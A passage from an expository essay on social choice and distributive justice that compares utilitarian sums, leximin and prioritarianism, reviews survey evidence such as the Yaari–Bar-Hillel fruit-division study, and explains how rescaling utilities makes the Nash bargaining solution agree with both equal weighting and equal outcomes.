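So under Hammond's axiom, moving from u to v never makes things worse if it helps the worse-off person, hurts the better-off one and doesn't reverse their positions. The transfer principle in the first section was similar but required the gain to equal the loss. Hammond's axiom applies however large the loss is compared with the gain, which d'Aspremont and Gevers call controversial.

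Moving from the division that maximises the sum to equal incomes raises Ida's welfare from 2.24 to 3.54 and lowers Jon's from 8.94 to 7.07. She gains 1.30 and he loses 1.87, but she is still worse off than he is, so under this axiom equal incomes are at least as good. Raising her income from 50 to 80 brings them both to 4.47, and this is at least as good as equal incomes for the same reason. If she got more than 80, Jon would be the worse off, and giving some back to him would be at least as good. The axiom therefore ranks equal welfare at least as high as any other division of the 100, whereas the weak equity axiom only rules out giving Ida less than half.

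### Large sacrifices for small gains

Suppose Ida's condition is much worse, and she gets only a hundredth of Jon's utility from any income. Maximising the sum of utilities gives Jon almost all the money. If they move to equal incomes, the least that the weak equity axiom allows, Jon loses 2.93 units of utility and Ida gains 0.07. Hammond's axiom favours going on to equal welfare, which requires an income of 99.99 for Ida and 0.01 for Jon. Compared with the division that maximises the sum, Jon then loses 9.9 units of utility and Ida gains 0.1, leaving both at 0.1.

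Utilitarians find this hard to accept, and Sen largely agreed with them about the axioms. He called the philosopher James Griffin's critique of the weak equity axiom "telling" and said the axiom was unnecessarily demanding. *Beyond Pareto Optimality* criticises it and other standards of equity that ignore the size of people's gains and losses. Leximin has the same fault. For two people, it ranks utilities of (3, 2) above (4, 1), a change that takes one unit from the first person and gives one to the second. It also ranks (3, 2) above (10, 1), where the first person loses seven units and the second still gains only one.

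It also ignores how many people make the sacrifice. Sen reported a proof that we can't avoid this by giving a worse-off person priority over one better-off person but not over many at once. The proof assumes that the rule must rank all outcomes, whatever people's utilities are, and that each comparison depends only on the two outcomes being compared. Imagine a thousand people at 10 and one person at 1. Lower one of the thousand to 3 and raise the worst-off person to 1.001. Only two people are affected, so this counts as an improvement under the limited priority. Repeat this for each of the others, and the worst-off person reaches 2 while a thousand people have fallen from 10 to 3. Since every step counts as an improvement, the whole series must too.

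Another utilitarian reply is that equality means giving equal weight to equal interests, which is Hare's idea and does not guarantee how well off people end up. Harsanyi claimed that only the sum avoids "unfair discrimination" between people's "equally urgent human needs". When Jon has 80 and Ida has 20, an extra unit of income would do either of them the same amount of good. Taking a unit from Jon to give to Ida therefore counts his interest in it for less than hers, and a utilitarian will ask what he has done to deserve that.

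Sen answered that how well off people are should count for something. His objection doesn't require that Ida always take priority over Jon. Any rule that gives some weight to her being worse off, as well as to the size of each person's gain, does more than add up the gains.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses a case from Thomas Nagel that makes this easier to accept. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other would from the city. Nagel still thinks it more urgent to help the worse-off child, though he adds that a large enough benefit to the healthy child could outweigh this. A parent who chose the city would still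 be showing equal concern for the healthy child.

The example with the hundredfold difference is a good reason to reject Hammond's axiom, but it doesn't show that we should maximize the sum of welfare. Someone can refuse to take nearly everything from Jon for a gain of 0.1 and still think that Ida should have more than 20 in the original case.

### What the two theorems assume

Social choice theorists have worked out which assumptions separate the sum from leximin. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, imagine a planner who knows everyone's utility in at least three possible states of society. The planner needs a rule that produces a complete and consistent ranking of the states, whatever the utilities turn out to be. They prove one theorem for the sum and another for leximin, and both use these three premises:

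- **Independence.** The ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two states.
- **Strong Pareto.** This is the condition from the first section, and it also makes two states equally good if everyone has the same utility in both.
- **Anonymity.** Exchanging people's utility functions leaves the ranking unchanged.

Independence and strong Pareto together require the planner to rank states using only the list of utilities in each.

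The sum is the only rule that satisfies the first three premises and a fourth about interpersonal comparisons. The fourth requires the ranking to stay the same if we add a different constant to each person's utilities, or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number. Adding 100 to all of Ida's utilities may lift her above Jon, but it doesn't change how much she gains or loses between two states. So the planner can compare people's gains and losses, but has to ignore who is better off.

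A small case shows how the proof works. In one state Ida has 2 and Jon has 9, and in another they have 5 and 6, so both states total 11. The last premise allows us to subtract 2 from Ida's utilities and 6 from Jon's. The lists become (0, 3) and (3, 0), which contain the same numbers in a different order, so by anonymity they are equally good. The original lists must then be equally good too. Strong Pareto makes (2, 10) better than (2, 9), and therefore better than (5, 6), so the state with the larger total is better. The subtraction removed the information that Ida was worse off than Jon in both states, which was the only reason to prefer (5, 6) to (2, 9).

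Equal weights come from anonymity. In their later survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers replace anonymity with a much weaker condition, which requires only that, for any two people, the planner regards some conflict between them as a tie. This gives a weighted sum in which everyone's weight is positive but the weights can be as unequal as we like.

The theorem for leximin changes what the planner may compare. The ranking must now stay the same if we apply a single increasing function to everyone's utilities, such as squaring them when they are all positive. This preserves who is better off than whom but changes the sizes of gains and losses. The theorem also needs two more premises:

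- **Separability.** As in Moulin's derivation, people with nothing at stake have no influence on the ranking.
- **Minimal equity.** The rule is not leximax, which looks at the best-off person first, then at the next best-off, and so on.

In the earlier choice between (2, 9) and (5, 6), the planner knows only that Ida is worse off than Jon in both states, that she prefers the second and that he prefers the first. The choice between (2, 1000) and (2.01, 3) has the same pattern, so the planner must decide it the same way. The planner can't rank the two states in such a choice as equal. If (2, 9) tied with (5, 6), it would also tie with (4, 6), which fits the same pattern. Then (5, 6) would tie with (4, 6), which violates strong Pareto. So the planner must side either with the worse-off person in every conflict of this kind or with the better-off person in every one, and minimal equity rules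 out the latter.

Separability extends this result to larger groups. A rule for three people that ranks states by the middle utility, then breaks ties by the lowest and finally the highest, satisfies every other premise. If a third person, Kay, has 0 in both states, moving Ida and Jon from (2, 9) to (5, 6) raises the middle utility from 2 to 5, so the rule ranks (5, 6) higher. If Kay has 20 in both, the same move lowers the middle utility from 9 to 6, so the rule ranks (2, 9) higher. The ranking therefore depends on Kay's utility, even though the move doesn't change it.

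| Condition | Utilitarian sum | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Premise | Premise |
| Strong Pareto | Premise | Premise |
| Anonymity | Premise | Premise |
| Separability | True, but the proof doesn't need it | Premise |
| Minimal equity | True, but the proof doesn't need it | Premise |
| Only gains and losses are comparable | Premise | False |
| Only levels are comparable | False | Premise |

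The sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so the choice between the two rules depends on the kind of comparison that the planner may make. D'Aspremont and Gevers also show that a stronger equity condition can replace the restriction on comparisons. Independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and a strict version of Hammond's axiom together lead to leximin, whatever comparisons are allowed. For a planner who accepts those four conditions, knowing the size of every gain and loss would not change the ranking.

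Each theorem assumes, rather than shows, that we should ignore levels or gains. If the planner can't make any comparisons between people, the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem leaves only rules that follow one person's strict preferences. Sen noted that we may be able to observe how well off Ida is, but her marginal utility also depends on how well off she would be with one more unit of income, which we don't observe. This could be a reason to trust comparisons of levels more, but it hardly justifies ignoring good evidence about gains.

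In Sen's example we can compare both levels and gains, and it would be natural to expect that a planner with both kinds of information could find a compromise. Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, provide a theorem for this case. It allows us to change everyone's utilities only in the same way, by adding one constant to all of them or multiplying them all by one positive number. For more than two people, the premises are strong Pareto, separability, anonymity, minimal equity and this invariance condition, with independence in the background. Any rule that satisfies them is either leximin or agrees with the sum whenever two totals differ. (The theorem doesn't settle what happens when the totals are equal.)

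If we also require continuity, so that very small changes in utility can't reverse a strict ranking, only the sum is left. Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (1.001, 2) above (1, 100), and would do the same with any number above 1 in place of 1.001, but reverses the ranking at exactly 1. So if we reject both the sum and leximin, we have to give up one of these premises.

### Priority for the worse off

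Parfit describes two outcomes that are useful for testing compromises. In outcome 1, A has 20 and B has 10. In outcome 2, A has 25 and B has 9. He stipulates that each unit is an equal benefit no matter how well off the recipient is, so the numbers already account for diminishing returns to money. Outcome 2 has the larger sum, 34 against 30, but outcome 1 ranks higher under leximin.

According to the priority view, or prioritarianism, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh it. *Prioritarianism* (Adler and Holtug, 2019) defines the view as ranking outcomes by the sum of a strictly increasing and strictly concave function of each person's well-being. "Strictly concave" means that each further unit of well-being adds less to the score than the one before. The alpha-fairness rules of the first section fit this definition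 whenever α is above 0. At α = 1, the product of the utilities is 200 for outcome 1 and 225 for outcome 2, so outcome 2 is better. At α = 2, the scores are −0.150 for outcome 1 and −0.151 for outcome 2, so outcome 1 is slightly better.

In Sen's example, Ida gets 39 of the 100 at α = ½, 50 at α = 1 and 61 at α = 2. A mild priority for the worse off, such as α = ½, gives her more than the 20 she gets when the sum is maximized, but still less income than Jon, which violates the weak equity axiom. The definition doesn't specify how much priority to give, and in this case the amount determines whether Ida gets more or less than half.

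Adler and Holtug list six axioms for prioritarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* explains that utilitarians accept three of them (anonymity and two Pareto conditions). The others are separability, continuity and a principle that gives greater weight to the worse off. Prioritarians avoid the theorem of Gevers and Deschamps by rejecting its invariance condition. If we add 100 to every utility in Parfit's example, the outcomes become (120, 110) and (125, 109), and the rule with α = 2 switches from outcome 1 to outcome 2, because it depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms. To use such a rule, we need a scale of welfare with more structure than the theorem assumes, such as a zero that isn't arbitrary, and it isn't obvious how we would get such a scale.

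A different compromise keeps the invariance condition and gives up separability. Suppose we give a weight of 3 to the worst-off of three people, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the best-off. If Ida goes from 2 to 6 and Jon from 20 to 13 while Kay stays at 0, the score rises from 24 to 25. If Kay stays at 30 instead, the score falls from 76 to 74. Prioritarians will think that Kay's position should make no difference to this choice, but it may be relevant to someone who cares about how people compare with one another.

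This is close to Parfit's distinction between priority and equality. A "telic" egalitarian thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. If Jon lost some of his welfare and Ida gained nothing, this egalitarian would have to call the change an improvement in one respect, while a prioritarian would see only a loss. Parfit also imagines a world in two halves that don't know of each other. Half the people could be at 100 and half at 200, or everyone could be at 140. Telic egalitarians can prefer the equal world even though its average is lower and the inequality between the halves could have no bad effects. The rule with α = 2 also ranks the equal world higher, because the people at 100 are badly off and would gain from the change, but it gives no weight to equality as such.

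Most people who value equality also value welfare, and Parfit thinks they have no principled way to weigh the two and can only say that a particular balance seems right. Prioritarians face what looks like much the same difficulty, because they have to choose how concave their function is. Parfit also describes "deontic" egalitarians, who object to inequality only when someone has acted unjustly. They would see no injustice in Ida being born with a disability, but they could object to how someone later divides the money.

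The main objection to the priority view comes from choices that affect one person. Suppose that only Ida is affected by a choice between two treatments. The first would leave her welfare at 20 or 10, with equal chances, and the second at 25 or 9, also with equal chances. Her expected welfare is 15 with the first and 17 with the second, so if we care only about her welfare, we have a good reason to choose the second. A prioritarian who applies the rule with α = 2 to each possible result and then takes the average chooses the first. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that the priority view treats a trade-off between one person's possible futures like a trade-off between different people.

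Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that the view is a plausible response to the fact that people are separate, though it grants that the view may disregard the unity of a single life. *Prioritarianism*, a pluralist defence that shares its title with Adler and Holtug's article, accepts that the two kinds of case differ morally but attributes the difference to autonomy. What a person wants for themselves matters when nobody else is affected, and a prioritarian can value that as well as welfare.

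The same arithmetic creates a conflict with Harsanyi's theorem. If everyone in a group faced Ida's choice, the rule with α = 2 would rank the first treatment higher, although each person has higher expected welfare with the second. This ranking violates the Pareto condition for gambles. Many prioritarians respond by rejecting the condition, as some egalitarians do for other reasons. The philosopher David McCarthy defends the principle that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but argues that the priority view built on it fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

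The priority view seems to give the right kind of answer for Nagel's two children, since it takes into account both the size of a benefit and how well off the child receiving it is. It is much less convincing as a guide to one person's gambles, and a defender probably has to explain why the two cases should be treated differently.

### Whether welfare is the right thing to equalise

Under the sum, leximin and the priority view, Ida's claim depends on her welfare. Sen thought this was a mistake, and he changed the example to show why. Suppose Ida is cheerful by temperament, or has learned to expect little, or believes she will be rewarded in an afterlife. She still gains less from extra income than Jon does, but she is now just as happy as he is. The weak equity axiom no longer applies, because she isn't worse off on the same income. Leximin gives her no extra help either, and the sum gives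 her less money than Jon, as before. But she still can't move about as he can, and Sen thought she might have a claim to help with that.

The opposite problem arises with expensive tastes. If someone needs champagne and caviar to be as happy as other people are with a sandwich and beer, equal welfare requires giving that person more money. Rawls avoided this by comparing the goods people have, which he called "primary goods", and holding people responsible for their own ends. For the same reason, his principle gives Ida nothing extra for her disability. Rawls worried that such hard cases distract our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that the problem is much wider, because people's needs vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and their body size.

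Sen proposed looking instead at "basic capabilities", the things people are able to do, such as move about, feed themselves adequately, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of their community. Income matters because of what it enables Ida to do, and cheerfulness doesn't make up for being unable to leave the house. Sen admitted that combining different capabilities into one index is a serious problem, and that their relative importance depends on the society. Interest in measures like this has grown since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a commission that Sen led with Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, and a United Nations expert group on going "Beyond GDP".

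In *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*, Matsuyama works out what equal capabilities would mean for dividing a single good between two people, one of whom, like Ida, can do less with any given amount. Matsuyama considers two rules, one that makes the two people's sets of possible achievements as similar as possible and one that maximizes the overlap between the sets. Both satisfy the 1974 version of the weak equity axiom. In an example with 10 units of the good, where the disadvantaged person needs twice as much to achieve the same things, both rules give that person 6.67 units, and the two people end up with identical options.

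In a second example, extra goods expand the two people's options in different directions, and the rules divide the goods differently. Making the two sets of options as similar as possible gives the disadvantaged person 6.15 units, but then each can do some things the other can't, so we can't say who has more freedom without deciding which achievements matter more. Making the overlap as large as possible gives the disadvantaged person 5.71 units and leaves the other with more freedom.

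Even if we agreed on an index of capabilities, the original dispute would remain. Sen pointed out that we could equalise the index, apply leximin to it, or judge each claim by how much it would add to the index, as a utilitarian does with welfare. If we maximised the sum of capabilities, and an extra unit of income increased Ida's mobility less than Jon's, the money would again go to Jon.

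## A survey on dividing fruit between two people with different needs

Sen and Nagel argued from their own reactions to invented cases. For *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) instead surveyed applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980. They gave the applicants a short problem about dividing fruit, in several versions, and asked which division would be just.

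Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. They want the fruit only for a vitamin, and the more of the vitamin they get, the better. Jones absorbs 100 mg from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith absorbs 50 mg from each piece of either fruit. They can't trade afterwards.

For now, let utility be milligrams of vitamin. Avocados are useless to Jones, so maximizing the sum and maximin both give all 12 to Smith. If Jones gets n of the 12 grapefruit, Jones receives 100n mg and Smith receives 600 + 50(12 − n) mg. The total is 1,200 + 50n mg, which is largest when Jones gets all 12 grapefruit, leaving Jones with 1,200 mg and Smith with 600 mg. Maximin gives Jones eight grapefruit and Smith four, so each receives 800 mg. Giving each person six of each fruit also equalizes the amounts, but at only 600 mg each, because Jones's six avocados are wasted.

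No set of fixed weights uniquely selects the maximin division. If Smith has twice Jones's weight, a grapefruit adds the same amount to the weighted total whoever gets it, so every way of dividing the grapefruit ties. With any other weights, either Jones or Smith gets all the grapefruit. Mild inequality aversion doesn't select the maximin division either, since the alpha-fairness rules give Jones all 12 grapefruit for every α up to 1.

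Of the 163 people who answered this version, 82% chose the division that gave each person 800 mg, 8% split both fruits equally, and 2% chose the division with the largest total.

### When Smith's body gets less from the fruit

In a second version, Smith got only 20 mg from each fruit. Equalising then gives Jones four grapefruit and each of them 400 mg. Compared with the division that yields the largest total, Jones loses 800 mg and Smith gains 160 mg. Even so, 82% of 146 respondents chose to equalise.

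This version also shows what people were equalising. In the first version, 800 mg was two thirds of what either person could have got from the whole shipment, so respondents might have been comparing people on a scale from worst to best, as relative utilitarianism does. At 20 mg, giving both people the same amount requires a different division from giving each the same fraction of their own maximum. Equal fractions would leave Jones with eight grapefruit, and only 7% chose that.

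In a third version, Smith's rate is 9.1 mg, and equalising gives each person about 200 mg but leaves Jones with only two grapefruit. Jones gives up 1,000 mg so that Smith can gain 91 mg. This was still the most popular answer, but only 38% of the 52 respondents chose it. Another 27% gave each person six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, and 12% chose the largest total. The group was small, but the fall from 82% is far too large to be due to chance.

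Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected maximin to lose its remaining support if Smith's rate fell further, because maximin would go on cutting Jones's share without limit. So most of the people who equalised in the first two versions were probably not committed to maximin. They accepted Jones losing two or even five milligrams for each one Smith gained, but many of them would have stopped equalising at eleven to one.

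### The same numbers as tastes

Another version replaced the vitamin with enjoyment. Jones detests avocados but likes grapefruit and will pay up to a dollar a pound for it. Smith likes both equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. They are in the same tax bracket, so income doesn't explain the difference. In a further version, Smith will pay only 20 cents a pound for either fruit.

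The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

| Division | Vitamin, Smith at 50 mg | Vitamin, 20 mg | Vitamin, 9.1 mg | Tastes, 50 cents | Tastes, 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of vitamin, or of value in dollars, with no fruit wasted | 82 | 82 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Largest total (Jones gets all the grapefruit, Smith all the avocados) | 2 | 3 | 12 | 35 | 47 |
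| Half of each fruit to each person | 8 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| Other listed divisions | 8 | 11 | 33 | 28 | 35 |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 52 | 122 | 102 |

When Smith's body got less from the fruit, most people gave Smith more of it. When Smith merely liked the fruit less, the share who gave Smith no grapefruit at all rose from 35% to 47%. A follow-up, *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992), describes the same pattern, in which people who get less out of a good receive more of it if the difference is one of need and less if it is one of pleasure.

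The needs and tastes versions are mathematically identical. In both, x grapefruit are worth 100x to Jones, while x grapefruit and y avocados are worth 50x + 50y to Smith. The sum, maximin and the Nash bargaining solution use only these numbers, so each must give the same answer in both versions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel concluded that no such rule can fit their respondents' answers. Economists call a rule welfarist if, as *Traditional questions in social choice* puts it, "only the individual subjective utilities matter". Schokkaert, in *Mr. Fairmind Is Post-Welfarist*, considers the evidence against welfarism more robust than the popularity of any particular division.

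One repair is to label each problem as one of needs or tastes, then use maximin for needs and the sum for tastes. This works for Jones and Smith, but Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubted it would work for much else. They borrowed Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. We could call that a need, a taste or a matter of productivity, and the sculptor's share would depend on the label we chose.

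A better reply for a utilitarian is that neither milligrams nor dollars are welfare. Respondents were told that more vitamin was always better, but not that every extra milligram did the same amount of good. Yaari and Bar-Hillel assumed in a footnote that the amounts were small enough for this not to matter. If returns diminished steeply, maximizing total welfare would also give the two people nearly equal amounts of vitamin. So the answers count heavily against maximizing total milligrams, but less heavily against maximizing total welfare.

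One of their other questions partly answers this reply, because it compares needs with needs. Grapefruit now contains only vitamin F and avocado only vitamin G. Jones needs F, and needs half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of it. Smith needs only G. Jones and Smith can end up with the same combinations of useful vitamin as in the first version, including 800 mg each, or 1,200 mg for Jones and 600 mg for Smith. This time only 37% of 110 respondents chose equal amounts, and 38% chose the largest total.

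Yaari and Bar-Hillel didn't try to explain the difference. It may depend on which fruit both people can use. In this version that fruit is the avocado, and the largest total comes from giving each person six. In the first version it was the grapefruit, and the largest total came from giving them all to Jones. Some respondents may have divided the contested fruit equally and paid little attention to the milligrams. A rule based only on utilities can't take account of which fruit is contested.

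The answers followed a third pattern when the two people differed in their beliefs. In this version, the numbers are the same as before, but Jones thinks that only grapefruit contains the vitamin, Smith thinks that both fruits do, and nobody knows who is right. Of 145 respondents, 34% split both fruits equally, which guarantees equal amounts of the vitamin if their bodies work alike. But 51% chose the division in which each person *believes* they are getting 800 mg, although the two beliefs can't both be true. In a similar question about two brothers who disagree about the value of a $1,000 estate, 52% of 62 respondents gave them $500 each. The other 48% gave $600 to the brother who thought it was worth $1,200 and $400 to the one who thought it was worth $800, so that each would think he had half.

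### Answer options and stakes

The applicants had five minutes to answer the fruit problem, which came at the end of their entrance examination. They chose from a short list of divisions that showed how much vitamin each person would get. In that setting, "800 and 800" could easily look like the correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

The list probably didn't restrict people much. They could write in a different division but hardly ever did, except in one question where the researchers had mistakenly supplied an unsuitable list and most respondents wrote in their own answer. The examination doesn't seem to explain the results either, since economists and economics students in Israel and the United States gave almost identical answers to the first version. But nearly all the respondents were young applicants or had studied economics, and none was dividing real fruit.

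Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested whether people answer differently when a question is hypothetical. They showed 1,602 American adults pairs of people, described by characteristics such as age, education and working hours, and asked how to divide each pair's monthly earnings. They told some respondents that one of the people was real and that one respondent's choice would set that person's pay for a month, between $500 and $5,700. These respondents made nearly the same choices as the others. When respondents answered some of the questions again a week later, the correlation with their first answers was 0.56, so individual answers were less stable than the averages. The experiment was about pay rather than health, but it makes it harder to dismiss the fruit answers just because they were hypothetical.

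How real the situation feels may matter more than whether anyone gets paid. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave 267 students in Bonn up to ten problems about goods that can't be divided. In the first problem, one person can have a good worth 49 to them, and the other can have a good worth 48 to them. A third good is worth 5 to either person. Giving it to the second person would harm nobody and make the totals 49 and 53, but 70% of the students threw it away, violating strong Pareto to keep the gap between the totals at one instead of four.

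Few people would probably do this with medicine. Comerford et al. (2023), in *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality*, asked 495 people in Britain and the United States to choose between total health and equal health. Fewer respondents held back gains from the better off when the question was about rationing during the COVID-19 pandemic than when it was abstract. Fruit containing an imaginary vitamin is closer to the abstract question, so the 82% may overstate how willing people really are to give up health for equality.

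In a problem with three people, only 9% of the students in Bonn chose the division with the largest total, which gave 47, 93 and 20, while 26% chose 45 each. Students were less strict about equality in another problem, where 216 of them could choose 45 each or a division worth 52, 48 and 51. Half took the unequal division and 9% took equality. The unequal division gave all three people more than 45, and the gaps between them were small.

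### How much priority people give to the worse off

A whole theory of justice is too complicated to put in a questionnaire. *Empirical social choice*, a chapter in Gaertner and Schokkaert's book of the same name, therefore suggests asking about one axiom at a time. The book compares the main theories of justice with data mostly from questionnaires of this kind.

Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, tested an equity axiom much like Hammond's on 418 students in Osnabrück between 1989 and 2003. The students chose whether a small society should spend a sum of money on teaching a disabled person basic skills or on educating an intelligent child. The disabled person would be worse off than the child either way. Students who chose the disabled person were then asked whether they would still do so if the same money could educate two children, then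 three, then four.

In 1989, 92% helped the disabled person rather than one child, and 72% of all the students never changed their minds. By 2003, the share who helped the disabled person over one child had slipped to 86%, but the share who never changed their minds had fallen to 32%. The decline remained after Gaertner allowed for differences in age, sex, work experience and family background. He suggests that underfunded universities and Germany's poor results in international school tests may have made education seem more urgent.

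Leximin would never switch to the children, however many of them benefited. The priority view would switch once enough of them did, and the sum might too, if the disabled person gained more than any one child. The questionnaire ranked people's positions but didn't give the size of their gains, so its results can't distinguish the priority view from the sum. They do suggest that most of the 2003 students were counting the children's gains in some way.

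In a more recent survey, *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) directly asked a representative sample of 2,068 British adults how much extra importance to give the worse off. They measured utility as life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They set the importance of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked respondents to rate the other steps. The median rating fell steadily, to 72 for a step from 5 to 6 and 49 for a step from 9 to 10. This corresponds to an α of 0.48 in the alpha-fairness formula, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's life satisfaction.

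An α of 0.48 fits the fruit results poorly. Applied to milligrams of vitamin, it gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, which only 2% of the Israeli respondents thought was just. Life satisfaction and vitamins are different things, but how the questions were asked probably explains some of the gap too. Layard and Oparina compare their survey with one by Crispin Cooper and colleagues, who asked 300 British adults to choose between gambles over life satisfaction. If a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100, a rise from 8 to 10 counts as between 2 and 13 in Cooper's survey, compared with more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's. In the same formula, the range of 2 to 13 corresponds to an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3.

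Many people also found the rating task confusing. About a fifth said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers gave an α of −0.10 because they tended to rate every step the same. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61, so the overall figure may be too low. On the other hand, the ratings stopped at 100, so nobody could say that helping a happier person mattered more than helping someone at 2.

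### Whether intuitions are evidence about justice

Even a perfect survey would only tell us what people think is just. Schokkaert quotes the economist Walter Bossert, who objects that a vote among uninformed people can't settle an ethical question and that we have to examine the arguments. Yaari and Bar-Hillel followed Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium rather than proposing a vote. In reflective equilibrium, we adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. They accepted that we may eventually have to overrule some judgements for the sake of a good theory, but thought the study of justice was still very far from that point.

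David Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, gives two reasons for considering public opinion. The first is that a theory of justice is supposed to guide people, so it has to connect with something they already believe. The second is that philosophers' intuitions may be unrepresentative. In American figures from 1999 that Miller cites, 80% of philosophers called themselves liberal, compared with 18% of the public. Philosophers may also adjust their intuitions, without noticing, to suit theories they already hold.

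The second reason seems stronger. Sen's objection to the sum depends on our finding it unfair that Ida gets 20 and Jon gets 80. If a philosopher's reaction of this kind counts, it is hard to see why similar reactions from 163 applicants about Smith should not. A utilitarian can reject both the philosopher's reaction and the applicants', but would then need an argument for the sum, such as Harsanyi's, that doesn't rest on intuitions about cases.

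## Bargaining weights that make equal weighting and equal outcomes agree

The survey questions about Jones and Smith used a common measure, milligrams of vitamin. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a deal when there is no such measure. Either of them can refuse, and we know only their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whose zeros and units are arbitrary. Nash set each person's zero, or baseline, at what that person would get if the two failed to agree, and left the units arbitrary. He argued that they should choose the deal with the largest product of gains over the baseline, which is called the Nash bargaining solution. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every product, so it doesn't change which deal is chosen.

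We can choose each person's unit so that the deal with the largest equal-weight sum also gives everyone the same gain, and that deal is always the Nash solution. When A and B share the resource, maximizing the Nash product splits it equally and gives them utilities of 7.07 and 2.83. If we divide A's utilities by 7.07 and B's by 2.83, both people have 1 at that split. On the new scales, the sum is √(2s) + √(2(1 − s)), where s is A's share, and is also largest when s is a half.

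The table shows how the rules come to meet. It leaves A's utilities alone and multiplies B's by a growing number.

| B's utilities multiplied by | A's share under the equal-weight sum | A's share under the equal-outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 2 | 61% | 39% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 59% |

A larger multiplier makes B's gains count for more, so maximizing the sum gives B more of the resource. It also makes B look better off, so the equal-outcome rule gives B less. The two rules divide the resource the same way when the multiplier is 2.5, which is 7.07 divided by 2.83.

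### Cookie Monster and Oscar the Grouch

If people's utilities are measured in badly chosen units, one person can end up with nearly everything. Garrabrant (2022) illustrates this with two Muppets in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, a LessWrong post. Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie, so anyone who maximises the sum of utilities should spend almost everything on cookies for him. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility never rises above a tiny fraction of a unit. If the worst-off person comes first, almost everything should be spent on Oscar, even though this would barely help him.

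If we multiply A's utilities by 100, maximizing the sum gives A 99.998% of the resource, while the equal-outcome rule gives B 99.998%. Maximizing the Nash product still gives them half each.

Garrabrant imagines choosing for a group without knowing which member you are, as Harsanyi's observer does. To maximise the sum of utilities, you need a probability of being each person and a unit for each person's utility. To maximise the utility of the worst-off person, you need a zero and a unit for each person. He thinks we have some idea of how to settle the probabilities and the zeros, but about the units he writes "I got nothing". For the Nash solution, you need only the probabilities and the zeros. It maximises the product of people's gains above their zeros, with each gain raised to the power of that person's probability. When the probabilities are equal, this is equivalent to maximising the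 ordinary product.

### The proof

The theorem assumes that at least one option gives everyone a gain and that the set of possible utilities is closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that any mixture of two available lists of utilities is also available. Lotteries guarantee this, because a coin toss between two options gives each person the average of their two utilities. For n people with equal probabilities, the proof goes as follows.

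1. Find the option with the largest product of gains. Everyone gains something from it, since a single zero would make the product zero.
2. Divide each person's gains by what they gain from that option. This divides every option's product by the same number, so the same option still has the largest product. Everyone's gain from it is now 1, and so is the product.
3. Suppose another option had a total gain of n + ε, with ε above zero. Take a lottery that leads to this option with a small probability p and otherwise to the Nash solution. If person i gains hᵢ from the new option, their expected gain from the lottery is 1 + p(hᵢ − 1). When p is small, the product of these gains is very close to 1 + pε, which is more than 1. That contradicts step 2, so no option has a total above n, and the Nash solution maximises the equal-weight sum.
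4. An option that gave everyone at least 1 and someone more than 1 would have a total above n. Step 3 rules this out, so nobody can get more than 1 unless someone else gets less. The Nash solution is therefore also best under maximin and leximin, and everyone's gain is equal.

Only the Nash solution can pass both tests. Suppose that on some scales an option gives everyone a gain of 1 and also has the largest sum of gains. Then the average gain from any other option is at most 1. Nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 can't have a product above 1, so this option also has the largest product of gains, which makes it the Nash solution.

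The uniqueness depends on everyone ending up equal. After the researcher Caspar Oesterheld asked whether the post had proved it, Garrabrant corrected the claim and gave an example with three people. A's utility can be at most 1, and the squares of B's and C's utilities can add up to at most 1. If we scale A's utility down far enough, A is the worst-off person in any reasonable outcome. Maximin then requires only that A get the full amount, so we can pick almost any efficient division between B and C and find scales on which it also maximises the sum.

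The lotteries also matter, because the equal outcomes in the theorem are equal *expected* gains. In Diamond's example of one indivisible good, the product of gains is 0 if either person gets the good outright and ¼ if they toss a coin, so the Nash solution is the coin toss. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to strictly preferring a lottery to every option it mixes, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule this out. Adding that restriction to some standard requirements leads to relative utilitarianism instead. Those who agree with Diamond about fair chances will see the preference for the toss as a merit.

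### From a step in a proof to a definition

The rescaling was already in Nash's proof. Nash asked for three things:

- The bargainers should not choose a deal if another would give both of them more.
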